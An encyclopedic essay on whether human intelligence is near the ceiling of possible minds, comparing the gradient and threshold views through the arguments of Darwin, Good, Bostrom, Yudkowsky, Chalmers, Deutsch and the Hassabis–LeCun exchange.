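# Is human intelligence near the peak of what is possible? The gradient view and its critics

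## What it means to call one mind more intelligent than another

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how close human intelligence is to the best any mind could achieve. There are four main views. On the *gradient view*, intelligence is a continuum without a final threshold, and humans stand low on it. On the *threshold view*, humans have crossed a line beyond which a mind can understand anything that is understandable at all. On the *many-dimensions view*, intelligence is a set of abilities that nobody can reduce to one scale without arbitrary choices. On the *limited-returns view*, intelligence above the human level adds little, because the world rather than the mind limits what can be achieved.

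People on these sides often use the same words for different things, "intelligence" first among them.

### Intelligence, generality and the human level

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered more than seventy definitions from psychology, philosophy and AI research and looked for what they shared. The definitions often described intelligence as a property of an agent (anything that acts) interacting with an environment, and related it to the agent's success at some goal and how well it copes when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter combined these features into the definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to a consensus. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial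 Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, add that the agent must reach its goals by using information, which rules out a river that always reaches the sea.

A rat counts as far more intelligent than a thermostat because it can find food in barns, sewers and laboratory mazes, while a thermostat reaches one goal in one kind of place. This definition depends on results, not on the mechanism that produces them. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost no parts in common, but both are engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Similarly, a brain and a computer program can both be intelligent if they do the same work, which the supplement divides into predicting what will happen and steering events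 toward a goal. Minds with different goals can be equally intelligent, just as generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled.

*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones for which neither evolution nor a designer prepared the mind. People can learn tax law and orbital mechanics, for example, though prehistoric humans needed neither. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, and researchers call such a system narrow. There is no sharp boundary between narrow and general intelligence, though. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, even the simplest system that uses information to reach goals succeeds in some environments, and no finite system succeeds in all of them.

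"Human-level" means doing about as well as people do. The phrase is vague because people differ. On any given task the *human range* runs from weak to world-class performance, so a machine inside that range matches some people and falls short of others. The standard is also purely relative. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, ask whether Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, is any good at chess. He is superb compared with other people but not compared with programs that are no longer hard to write, and Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans in general are bad at the game.

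A mind can be general without being at human level, or the reverse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Deep Blue was above human level at chess but had no generality. People treat the two ideas as one mostly for convenience, because humans are the clearest known example of general intelligence and "as good as a person" gives engineers a concrete target. A machine with a *jagged profile*, superhuman on some tasks and below human on others, might also roughly equal a human overall without resembling one on any particular task.

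A *superintelligence* is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its current sense, and his definition in *FAQ* (1998) explicitly includes general wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. The statistician I. J. Good described much the same thing in 1965 as an "ultraintelligent machine".

### Three ways of putting things in order

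If runners cross a finish line and nobody has a clock, the result is a *ranking*. It gives the order in which they finished but not the time between them. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also a ranking, in which a mineral goes above whatever it can scratch. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but the even spacing doesn't show how much harder one is than another. On one measure of absolute hardness, the three score 200, 400 and 1,500, so the gap between corundum and diamond is more than five times the gap between topaz and corundum. Such measures are possible for minerals because hardness can be tested in ways other than scratching, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out.

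Temperature in degrees Celsius has *meaningful distances*. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the gap between 20 and 30. That doesn't make 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, since zero is only the freezing point of water. Lengths have a true zero, so one length can be twice another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew up the standard classification of scales, and the version of his table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores on mental tests as mere rankings, next to mineral hardness. It lists standard scores, which include IQ, among the scales with meaningful distances, followed by a question mark.

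A ranking could establish that some possible minds stand above humans, but not that they stand *far* above, which the gradient view requires. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives an example of how much depends on the spacing. A chess program's skill *I* climbs steadily toward perfect play, which scores 1, so its progress looks modest and finite. If the same program is measured by 1/(1 − *I*), a skill of 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and the score grows without limit as the program nears perfection. The chess is unchanged, and both formulas put every program in the same order. Hutter finds the original scale more natural here, but that is a judgement about chess that the ordering alone could not have supplied.

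One response is to compare minds without measuring the distance between them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares two agents only by the sets of environments in which each outperforms the other. A huge margin counts for no more than a tiny one, much as a chess rating depends on wins, draws and losses but not on how lopsided the games were.

A *partial order* is weaker still, because some pairs have no ranking. Suppose someone is choosing a flat and cares only about size and rent. A flat that is both larger and cheaper than another is better. If it is larger but more expensive, neither is better until the renter decides how much the extra space is worth. The first flat *dominates* the second when it does at least as well on every count and better on at least one, so we can rank them without deciding how much each count matters.

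Strict dominance between minds is rare. People cannot detect electric fields in water, as some fish can, or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, as some pocket-sized machines can. Ranking a human against these fish or machines requires deciding how much each task counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone can do this without being arbitrary. They argue that for any formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different result. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki similarly stresses that machine and human intelligence are not directly comparable on a single scale.

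The difficulty affects some of the terms above more than others. "Human-level overall" depends heavily on how abilities are weighted, since it requires setting strengths in one domain against weaknesses in another. The weights hardly matter for "superintelligence", because a mind that greatly exceeded the best humans in virtually every domain would come very close to dominating them, and almost any sensible weighting would put it ahead. We can therefore define superintelligence without building a scale for all minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute the forecast, since they expect powerful AI systems to keep some weaknesses that humans lack.

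### Degrees, one scale, and room above

Arguments over the gradient view tend to mix three claims: that ability comes in degrees with no threshold, that minds can be compared on one scale, and that minds much more intelligent than ours are possible. Each can be true while the other two are false.

Athletic ability comes in degrees but has no single scale. No amount of training turns a person into a complete athlete, and whether a champion sprinter is a better athlete than a champion swimmer depends on the events chosen. The best athletes may also already be close to what a human body can do, which would leave little room for improvement.

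Hutter uses noughts and crosses as a miniature world in which the meaning of intelligence is beyond dispute. Players can be ranked on a single scale by how well they avoid mistakes. The scale ends at perfect play, which many children reach and no superintelligence could improve on.

Computers show that there can be much room above without either of the other claims being true. Any ordinary computer has *universality*, the ability to carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Universality is a threshold, and no later ordinary computer crosses a higher one. Two universal machines may still have no overall ranking if one has a faster processor and the other has more memory, so that each does better on some jobs. Both may also be far less powerful than later machines. The computers of 1960 had already crossed the threshold, but nearly all of the improvement in speed and memory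 came afterward.

Real positions in the debate are mixed in the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that intelligence is a matter of degree with no definitive threshold, and that any scale for it is arbitrary. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that human intelligence is general "in any meaningful way", yet they expect machines to learn to surpass people at anything important that people do. So a critic of the idea of general intelligence can still believe that minds well above the human level are possible. Hutter accepts degrees and offers a scale, but is less sure how far above humans intelligence can go. He sees no good argument that humans are near the top and doubts that they are already near-optimal at reaching their goals, but admits that he cannot rule it out.

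The gradient view holds that intelligence comes in degrees and that minds could be more intelligent than ours. It is less clear whether the view also requires a single scale for all minds. If some possible mind were better than human minds at almost every mental ability, it would rank above them on any reasonable weighting of those abilities, even if bats, chess programs and people could not all be ranked on a single scale.

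### Two meanings of "absolute intelligence"

The phrase "absolute intelligence" can refer to a minimum level beyond which a mind can understand everything that is understandable, though perhaps slowly and with extensive written notes. It can also refer to a maximum level that nothing can exceed.

In chess, what a player could work out in principle differs from what the player can actually do. Anyone who knows the rules and has unlimited time and patience could find the best move in any position by following every line of play to its end, so in a thin sense all of chess is already within a beginner's reach. A perfect player would actually make the best move each time. The skill that people admire in chess lies between knowing the rules and playing perfectly.

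Defenders of the threshold view are describing a minimum level of intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time, memory and attention people handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The gradient view holds that intelligence can increase beyond any such minimum, but it is compatible with a maximum. The formal version of Legg and Hutter's definition gives every agent a score between zero and one. The most intelligent agent under this definition is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run, though machines might come ever closer to it. The existence of such a maximum is not evidence that humans are near it.

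### Faster, more, and better

In a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, and it need not be any faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

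Adding minds is the most limited of these routes, because it works only on jobs that can be split into parts, and the minds working on those parts have to communicate. One person thinking ten times faster than normal would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

Many people suspect that greater speed can improve a mind only so far. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. If it would not, then some thinking is better in a way that no amount of lesser thinking can replace, and "strong superhumanity" might stand to humans as humans stand to dogs. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book, thought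 such qualitative advantages harder to predict than speed and possibly more important. However, the dog example does not show that any such advantage exists above humans. A defender of the threshold view can agree about the dog and say that humans have already crossed the threshold, with only speed and memory left to gain.

The boundary between a faster mind and a better one is not sharp, as Bostrom acknowledged in 1998. Hutter notes that if a mind and its whole world speed up together, nothing changes from the inside. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to think before each move, so its decisions should improve, at least until it runs short of information. It then appears more intelligent to an observer who sees only its decisions. A chess player with an hour per move plays better than the same player with a minute, and an opponent who could not see the clock might attribute the difference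 to talent. Bostrom also expects each form of superintelligence to be able to bring about the others in time. For example, a fast enough mind could use its extra thinking time to design a better one.

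## The gradient view: humans stand low on a long scale

The gradient view makes one claim about minds below ours and another about minds that could exist above ours. Charles Darwin argued for the first in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He granted that the gap between any human and the cleverest ape was immense. He wrote that an ape that could describe itself honestly would admit that it could plan a raid on a garden or crack nuts with a stone, but could not make a stone into a tool, much less do mathematics. Still, he held that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind". Memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all occur in other animals, sometimes only in rudimentary form.

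Abstract thought and self-awareness were harder cases, since perhaps only humans had them. Darwin suggested that they might be side effects of other highly developed abilities, which came mainly from the long use of language. He also asked at what age a child acquires the power of abstraction. Newborns lack it and adults have it, but presumably no child acquires it on a particular day. Darwin thought that a lamprey, a primitive jawless fish, was further from an ape in mental power than an ape is from a human, and that countless gradations lay between the lamprey and the ape.

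None of this shows that anything could be more intelligent than humans. Intelligence could have increased in small steps and still have reached its limit in us, so someone who believes it has can accept everything Darwin wrote.

The argument about minds above the human level came from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He was answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could spend twice as much and build a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the new machine could design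 a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Good gave no calculation for the factor of two. The more important point is his assumption that human intelligence is not a natural stopping point for an engineer. Luke Muehlhauser spelled this out in *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011), calling the human level an accidental marker that evolution left where it did because neurons fire slowly and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. A machine can be the size of a building, and its makers can inspect and edit its workings in ways not yet possible with a brain.

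The view is now common among people who build AI systems as well as those who fear them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, lists as the first key point of its case that there is no ceiling at the human level. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), describes a continuum of machine intelligence that runs past the human level toward a theoretical endpoint, an ideal agent of the kind AIXI represents. It places superintelligence at the point where one system outperforms large organizations of people. If the paper is right about the continuum, human-level AI might be one of a series of upheavals rather than a single great change. The paper adds that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

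### Einstein and the village idiot

The best-known picture of the gradient view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two diagrams he used in lectures. The first is a horizontal line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. He thinks intelligence looks this way in everyday life because other humans are the only minds we deal with socially. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left, with the two humans almost touching, and the line continues to the right.

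Yudkowsky puts Einstein and the idiot close together because they have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and what made Einstein special was probably minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky compares to adjustments to an engine. He thinks the idiot's brain differs far more from a chimpanzee's than from Einstein's, and he adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

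Yudkowsky also has a reason for leaving so much of the line empty. Humans evolved to hunt and to argue over who gets the meat, and he finds it remarkable that anyone could use such a brain for physics. Despite its trillions of connections, it struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. This is decent evidence that the brain is badly suited to some intellectual work, but weaker evidence that a much better all-round design exists, since a brain that multiplied well might have had to give up something else. Yudkowsky uses the planet-sized computers of science fiction to show what could stand on the right of the line, and he admits that arguing from fictional examples is a fallacy.

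Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the second diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit. According to Yudkowsky, he objected that the picture looked wrong and that Einstein belonged far over to the right. Yudkowsky, who had been reading about planet-sized brains since he was twelve, was speechless and put the disagreement down to a cultural gap.

A less dramatic explanation is that Hofstadter and Yudkowsky had different quantities in mind. If the line measures talent for theoretical physics, Hofstadter's placement is correct, because Einstein belongs far to the right and the village idiot and the chimpanzee sit together at about zero. If it measures language and understanding other people, Yudkowsky's is correct, because the two humans are close and the chimpanzee is well behind. If it measures recognizing objects and finding one's way around, all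 three are close together.

Readers of the essay raised much the same problem in 2008. One wrote that everyone could agree on the order of the points, but the line had no unit, so nobody could say whether Einstein was 20 percent more intelligent than the reader or ten times as intelligent. Another distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. Evolution took far longer to get from the apes' ancestors to humans than to produce the differences among humans, so the diagram looks right as a scale of design effort but much less obviously right as a scale of accomplishment. Shared brain parts don't support the diagram without some further measure either, because a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum.

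Yudkowsky conceded that these were different scales, though he doubted that they would diverge very much. He said he was interested in whatever produces accomplishments, and that accomplishments are a poor guide to it. If one Einstein were put in an asylum while his identical twin did physics, historians would rank them very differently. He also imagined a virus that killed so many clever people that the whole range of human ability shifted downward. The next generation would still have physicists, who would have grown up as the bright children in their class but in our world might have managed a fast-food restaurant.

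The thought experiment supports the idea that schooling and social position widen the differences between people. But it doesn't show that the new physicists would discover relativity, which is presumably what Hofstadter cared about.

### The first species to get there

Bostrom adopted Yudkowsky's comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), and added an argument from evolution that doesn't depend on anatomy. Humans, he wrote, are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and they fill that niche because they got there first. Written out in full, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

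1. Intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors.
2. Civilization began soon, by evolutionary standards, after some species became intelligent enough to sustain it.
3. So that species had little time to rise above the minimum before civilization began.
4. Human brains have changed little since.
5. So humans today are close to the minimum.

Step 1 rules out a sudden leap, which could have landed our ancestors far above the minimum. Darwin's theory favours gradual change, since he thought natural selection worked mainly on small differences between individuals. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, thought it could have given early humans a brain only slightly better than an ape's. Darwin replied in *The Descent of Man* that curiosity, memory and reason had been useful long before civilization, for making traps, rafts, weapons and fire. If so, a gradual rise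 is easy to explain, but intelligence could also have kept rising well past the minimum while something else held back civilization.

That makes step 2 the weak point. Our species is a few hundred thousand years old, and farming began only about twelve thousand years ago. If people had brains like ours for most of that time, they had enough intelligence to farm but perhaps lacked accumulated knowledge, large enough populations, or the warm and stable climate that followed the last ice age. This objection contradicts Bostrom's 2009 claim that brain power was arguably the chief limit on the pace of civilization.

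Our species' long wait before farming does little to weaken the argument. Three hundred thousand years is only about a twentieth of the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so intelligence had little time to rise further. The argument would be in more trouble if some earlier human species could have developed farming, and eventually factories, given our climate and enough time. Nobody knows whether one could have, but if so, our ancestors passed the minimum intelligence required long before anyone planted a field, and we could be well above it.

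Civilization may also require things unrelated to the brain. Darwin credited human dominance to intellect, social habits and the body together, and thought that people could not have achieved it without their hands. Good mentioned an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and said that some whales might be ultraintelligent. He may not have been entirely serious, but even a highly intelligent whale could not light a fire. If civilization needs several ingredients, it starts when the last one arrives, so its date is evidence of the minimum intelligence required only if intelligence came last.

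Even if the argument survives these objections and humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilization, it doesn't follow that there is much room above them. That minimum might be close to the maximum possible for any mind. Most holders of the gradient view would call that an unlikely coincidence, and I. J. Good's successors have generally treated it as one. Defenders of the threshold view don't think it would be a coincidence, because they hold that the ability that made civilization possible also lets humans understand everything else. Conversely, if the objection about climate and culture is correct and humans are some way above the minimum, that gives no reason to think they are near the maximum.

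### Extending whatever worked

The philosopher David Chalmers looked for an argument that would not rest on human history. In *The Singularity* (2010), he uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that the step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level machine. If they use an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems, they will soon be able to build AI+.

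Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds every day, but as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has the same limitation, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. If a machine learning program reaches the human level, however, its makers can improve it or train it for longer, and it would be odd if every such improvement stopped working at just that point. Artificial evolution and ordinary programming seem extendible in the same way.

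An opponent could answer that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that we might be at a *local maximum*, where any small change would make us less intelligent even though more intelligent designs exist. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached an upper limit. He doubts the local maximum because minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many possible routes to higher intelligence, and because a designer can jump to a distant design that evolution could never have reached in small steps.

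The step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a further premise, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence keeps rising forever but never gets more than about 21 percent above the starting point, which is far short of superintelligence. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, although he suspects that a 10 percent gain would bring breakthroughs worth more than another 10 percent.

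In 2010 Chalmers could only guess which method would bring machines close to the human level. The leading systems today come from machine learning, which is on his list of extendible methods, and their makers keep extending it. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth of about 1.5 times in computing power per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in the efficiency of algorithms to get roughly a tenfold increase each year in the effective computing power available for AI. They leave open how much intelligence this increase would produce. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing as the step before, even this growth yields only steady progress. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a similar doubt in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), suggesting that even if machines had the full range of human research skills, their progress might flatten out because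 of rising complexity or fundamental limits.

Another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes for planning purposes that AI progress will not stop at the human level. It argues that machines already exceed the best humans at several tasks and are becoming more general. Its authors also looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the level of the most capable humans, and found none. They describe this evidence as somewhat anecdotal, which is fair. Their failed search is a good reason not to plan around a ceiling at exactly the human level, but a slightly higher ceiling remains possible.

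### More general and less general

All of this treats intelligence as something a mind can have more of. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this is true of generality too. A critic might hold that generality is all or nothing, even if speed and memory come in degrees. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two famous game-playing programs to show that one can be more general than the other.

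Deep Blue could not play draughts or the harder board game Go. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, broke the existing records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. Neither program could do everyday tasks such as buying milk. But the newer method did better than Deep Blue at chess and also worked on games that Deep Blue could not play, so we can call it more general.

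To explain what the difference might be, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two women who have moved to a new town. Alice memorizes the route from her house to each place she needs to visit. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, or even help plan another town's streets. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we should judge a mind's generality by how much it can learn, not how much it already knows. Humans are more general than mice in this sense. A mouse can learn a maze, but humans learned to fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale, though nothing in their evolution had prepared them for either.

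They admit that this falls short of a theory. They write that nobody has a mature formal account of generality, and that they don't know how to count environments or challenges so that "a wider range" could be expressed as a number. They mention Legg and Hutter's formal definition of universal intelligence in a note, but evidently don't think it settles the matter.

The lack of a theory matters most for minds above the human level. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and people show that generality has degrees up to the human level, but not whether those degrees continue above it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human generality is incomplete, since people cannot learn to play chess as well as the best programs, "at least within the time limits of the game". A defender of the threshold view will reply that, without the time limits, a person could perhaps find the same moves.

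### If the scale is only a ranking

If the line in Yudkowsky's diagram is only a ranking, with no unit, then the distance between Einstein and the village idiot is undefined, and "low on a long scale" has no literal meaning. Chalmers's definition of AI++ also loses its meaning, since it compares the gap between a mouse and a human with the gap between a human and a machine. Chalmers notes that for almost any measure on which his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is a rescaled version on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of how intelligent things are. This restriction is reasonable, but it is an obvious point for critics to challenge.

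Much of the gradient view doesn't depend on how far apart minds are on the scale. Darwin's claim requires only intermediate cases between apes and humans. The extension argument requires a machine more intelligent than any human, by any margin. The comparison between Deep Blue and AlphaGo requires only a list of what each method can do.

Chalmers also offers a way to give "far" a meaning without measuring intelligence in general. We can pick a particular ability that has a natural measure and that can be used to improve itself. His example is programming, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that is a better programmer still. A machine that did a year of a good programmer's work in an hour would be far better at programming, whatever we think about scales of intelligence. Chalmers expects that enough other abilities would improve along with it to make the outcome interesting,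 but he regards this as an open question and finds it easier to believe for calculation than for wisdom. If nearly all of them improved, the machine would come close to dominating us.

The distances in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments are real, but Yudkowsky's is a difference in brain design and Bostrom's is a length of evolutionary time, and neither is a distance in ability. Neither shows how much more intelligent a mind could be, though both bear on how hard it might be to produce one. Hofstadter's objection therefore weakens the gradient view less than it first appears to. If Einstein belongs far to the right of the village idiot, and only minor adjustments to the same brain put him there, then minor adjustments can greatly increase intelligence. A few more might do so again, unless Einstein happened to be near the point where they stop helping.

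## The threshold view: humans can already understand anything

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be understood. In his view, a more intelligent being might reach an idea sooner, but people could reach it too. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, but Deutsch thinks this is impossible.

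### Jumps to universality

Deutsch starts by observing that one small change can sometimes give a limited system unlimited reach. He calls such a change a jump to universality. Roman numerals eventually require new symbols as numbers get larger, while our ten digits can express any whole number. Similarly, replacing a script that has one sign per word with an alphabet lets people write new words without inventing new signs.

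Computers made the same jump. Charles Babbage designed his first machine, the Difference Engine, to produce certain kinds of mathematical tables. His second, the Analytical Engine, would have taken instructions from punched cards, and in principle it could have done any calculation, though he never finished building it.

In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that works like a clerk with an endless strip of paper divided into squares. The clerk looks at one square at a time and follows a short list of rules, such as "if the square holds a 1, erase it, move one square to the left and go to rule 7". One list of rules adds numbers and another sorts names into alphabetical order. Turing found a single list that can do the work of all the others. If someone writes any other list on the strip in a suitable code, a clerk following Turing's list will carry it out. A machine that can do this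 is *universal*, or Turing-complete. Turing also proved that there are well-defined questions that no such machine can answer. But as far as anyone knows, no computer of any design can calculate something that Turing's clerk could not.

The science-fiction writer Greg Egan applied this to minds in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009). He said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, his 1988 Amiga could do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time. He suspected that something similar is true of any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. Billion-year-old aliens would know a great deal that we don't, but we could understand it with enough patience "and a very large notebook".

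### From computers to people

Deutsch's full argument has several steps:

1. Some systems gain unlimited reach in a single jump.
2. Computers have made this jump, so every universal computer can do the same computations, given enough time and memory.
3. Thinking is a form of computation, and the human brain is a universal computer.
4. So no other mind can do a computation that is impossible for a human brain with enough time and memory.
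5. People have also made a second jump and become *universal explainers*, able to create an explanation of anything that has one.
6. So another mind can differ from ours only in speed, memory and what it happens to know.

Step 2 is well established. Deutsch says in *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024) that aliens could have faster computers with more memory than ours, "but that's it", unless our best physics is wrong.

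A good reason to accept step 3 is that a person can learn to do the clerk's job. Anyone who can follow simple rules with a pencil can, in principle, carry out any computation. The fact that a computer could simulate a brain doesn't show that the brain is a universal computer, because a computer can also simulate a tree, which isn't one.

Step 5 matters most, and Deutsch is more tentative about it. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes him as saying he is only guessing that any true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like us. He allows that other levels of universality could exist, but knows of no good argument that they do.

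Deutsch argues against Rees that if the human brain lacks only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no such aid could remove the limit, then in Deutsch's view Rees is claiming that part of the world cannot be explained, which is no better than believing in the supernatural. But there is a third possibility, which is that something might be inexplicable to us and still have a natural explanation that a larger or differently built brain could grasp.

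Interviewers have asked Deutsch what his view implies about animals and other people. Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, asked why we might not be to a superintelligence what a chicken is to us. Deutsch replied that a chicken has too little memory, but that a chimpanzee's brain could probably hold the knowledge that makes someone a person, though we have no way to put it there without very fine surgery to rewire the brain. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they acquired the right background and came to want it enough. Except in cases such as brain damage, he attributes such difficulties to software, meaning what people have learned and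 care about, rather than hardware.

He needs this answer because if ordinary differences between healthy brains meant that some people could never understand quantum computing, the threshold would run through the middle of the human population. It would be odd for the last threshold to lie there, with nothing further for the top half of humanity to cross.

To explain the long wait before farming, Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that our ancestors could think creatively even before they were anatomically modern, but used the ability almost entirely to copy their elders. In his account, their cultures survived by suppressing new ideas, so almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years. This is a conjecture, because nobody can observe how prehistoric parents treated inventive children. If it is right, humans were far more intelligent than farming required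 long before anyone farmed.

### Hassabis and LeCun

The same dispute broke out publicly among AI researchers in December 2025. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. For example, he says people are terrible at chess because they don't have the memory to explore the enormous number of ways a game could go.

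Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree, a point related to the no free lunch theorem. But he said a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are both "approximate Turing Machines". As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game, let alone play it as well as Magnus Carlsen.

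LeCun agreed that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete. But he argued that the brain is hopelessly inefficient at the vast majority of computational problems, so it does badly whenever time and memory are limited, as in chess.

By this point LeCun and Hassabis hardly disagreed about the facts. Both accept that a person could carry out any computation in principle but only a few in practice. LeCun thinks a word like "general" should describe what happens in practice, while Hassabis thinks the theoretical reach is important in its own right. But Hassabis went beyond Turing when he said that such a system could *learn* anything computable. A universal machine can run any program someone gives it. Finding the right program is usually much harder, and Turing's result doesn't show that people can always do it.

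### Thirty-two million years

A leading AI chip does about 10^15 (a million billion) simple arithmetic operations in one second. A person who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to do as many, roughly five times as long as the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the person also wrote down one character per operation, the paper would make a stack more than 30,000 kilometres high.

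If the computation could be split into independent parts, all eight billion people on Earth could finish it together in about a day and a half. But if each step depended on the one before, only one person could work at a time, and the others could only take over when that person died.

So a difference in "only speed and memory" can determine whether something ever gets done. Deutsch accepts this for some problems. He told Patel that we could not solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. His main reply is that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use that computer, or later connect the same technology to our brains.

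Harris asked what would happen if the machines got there first. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch answered that a machine would have to get one year ahead before it could get 20,000 years ahead, and that by then we would have brain add-ons that let us keep up. He may be right, but this is a forecast about the order in which engineers will invent things, and it doesn't follow from the theory of computation.

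The reply also changes what "human" means in the argument. Rees was talking about brains like the ones we have now. If we count what a brain could do after unlimited improvement, then by Deutsch's own account a chimpanzee would need only some surgery to understand quantum theory. The gradient view is consistent with the idea that humans could become far more intelligent by adding to their brains.

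### Following the steps and getting the point

Meteorologists understand a good deal about storms, though none could do the arithmetic behind a weather forecast in a lifetime. A proof checker, a program that tests each line of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic, can follow every step without error and understand none of it. So doing the whole computation seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

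One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrates the second point with a function that grows extremely fast. He says that with infinite time and an infinite notebook he could perhaps calculate one of its enormous values, but this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another commenter imagines teaching his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of advanced mathematics. The child could learn each operation but would have no idea why he was doing it, and if he forgot a rule he could not work it out again.

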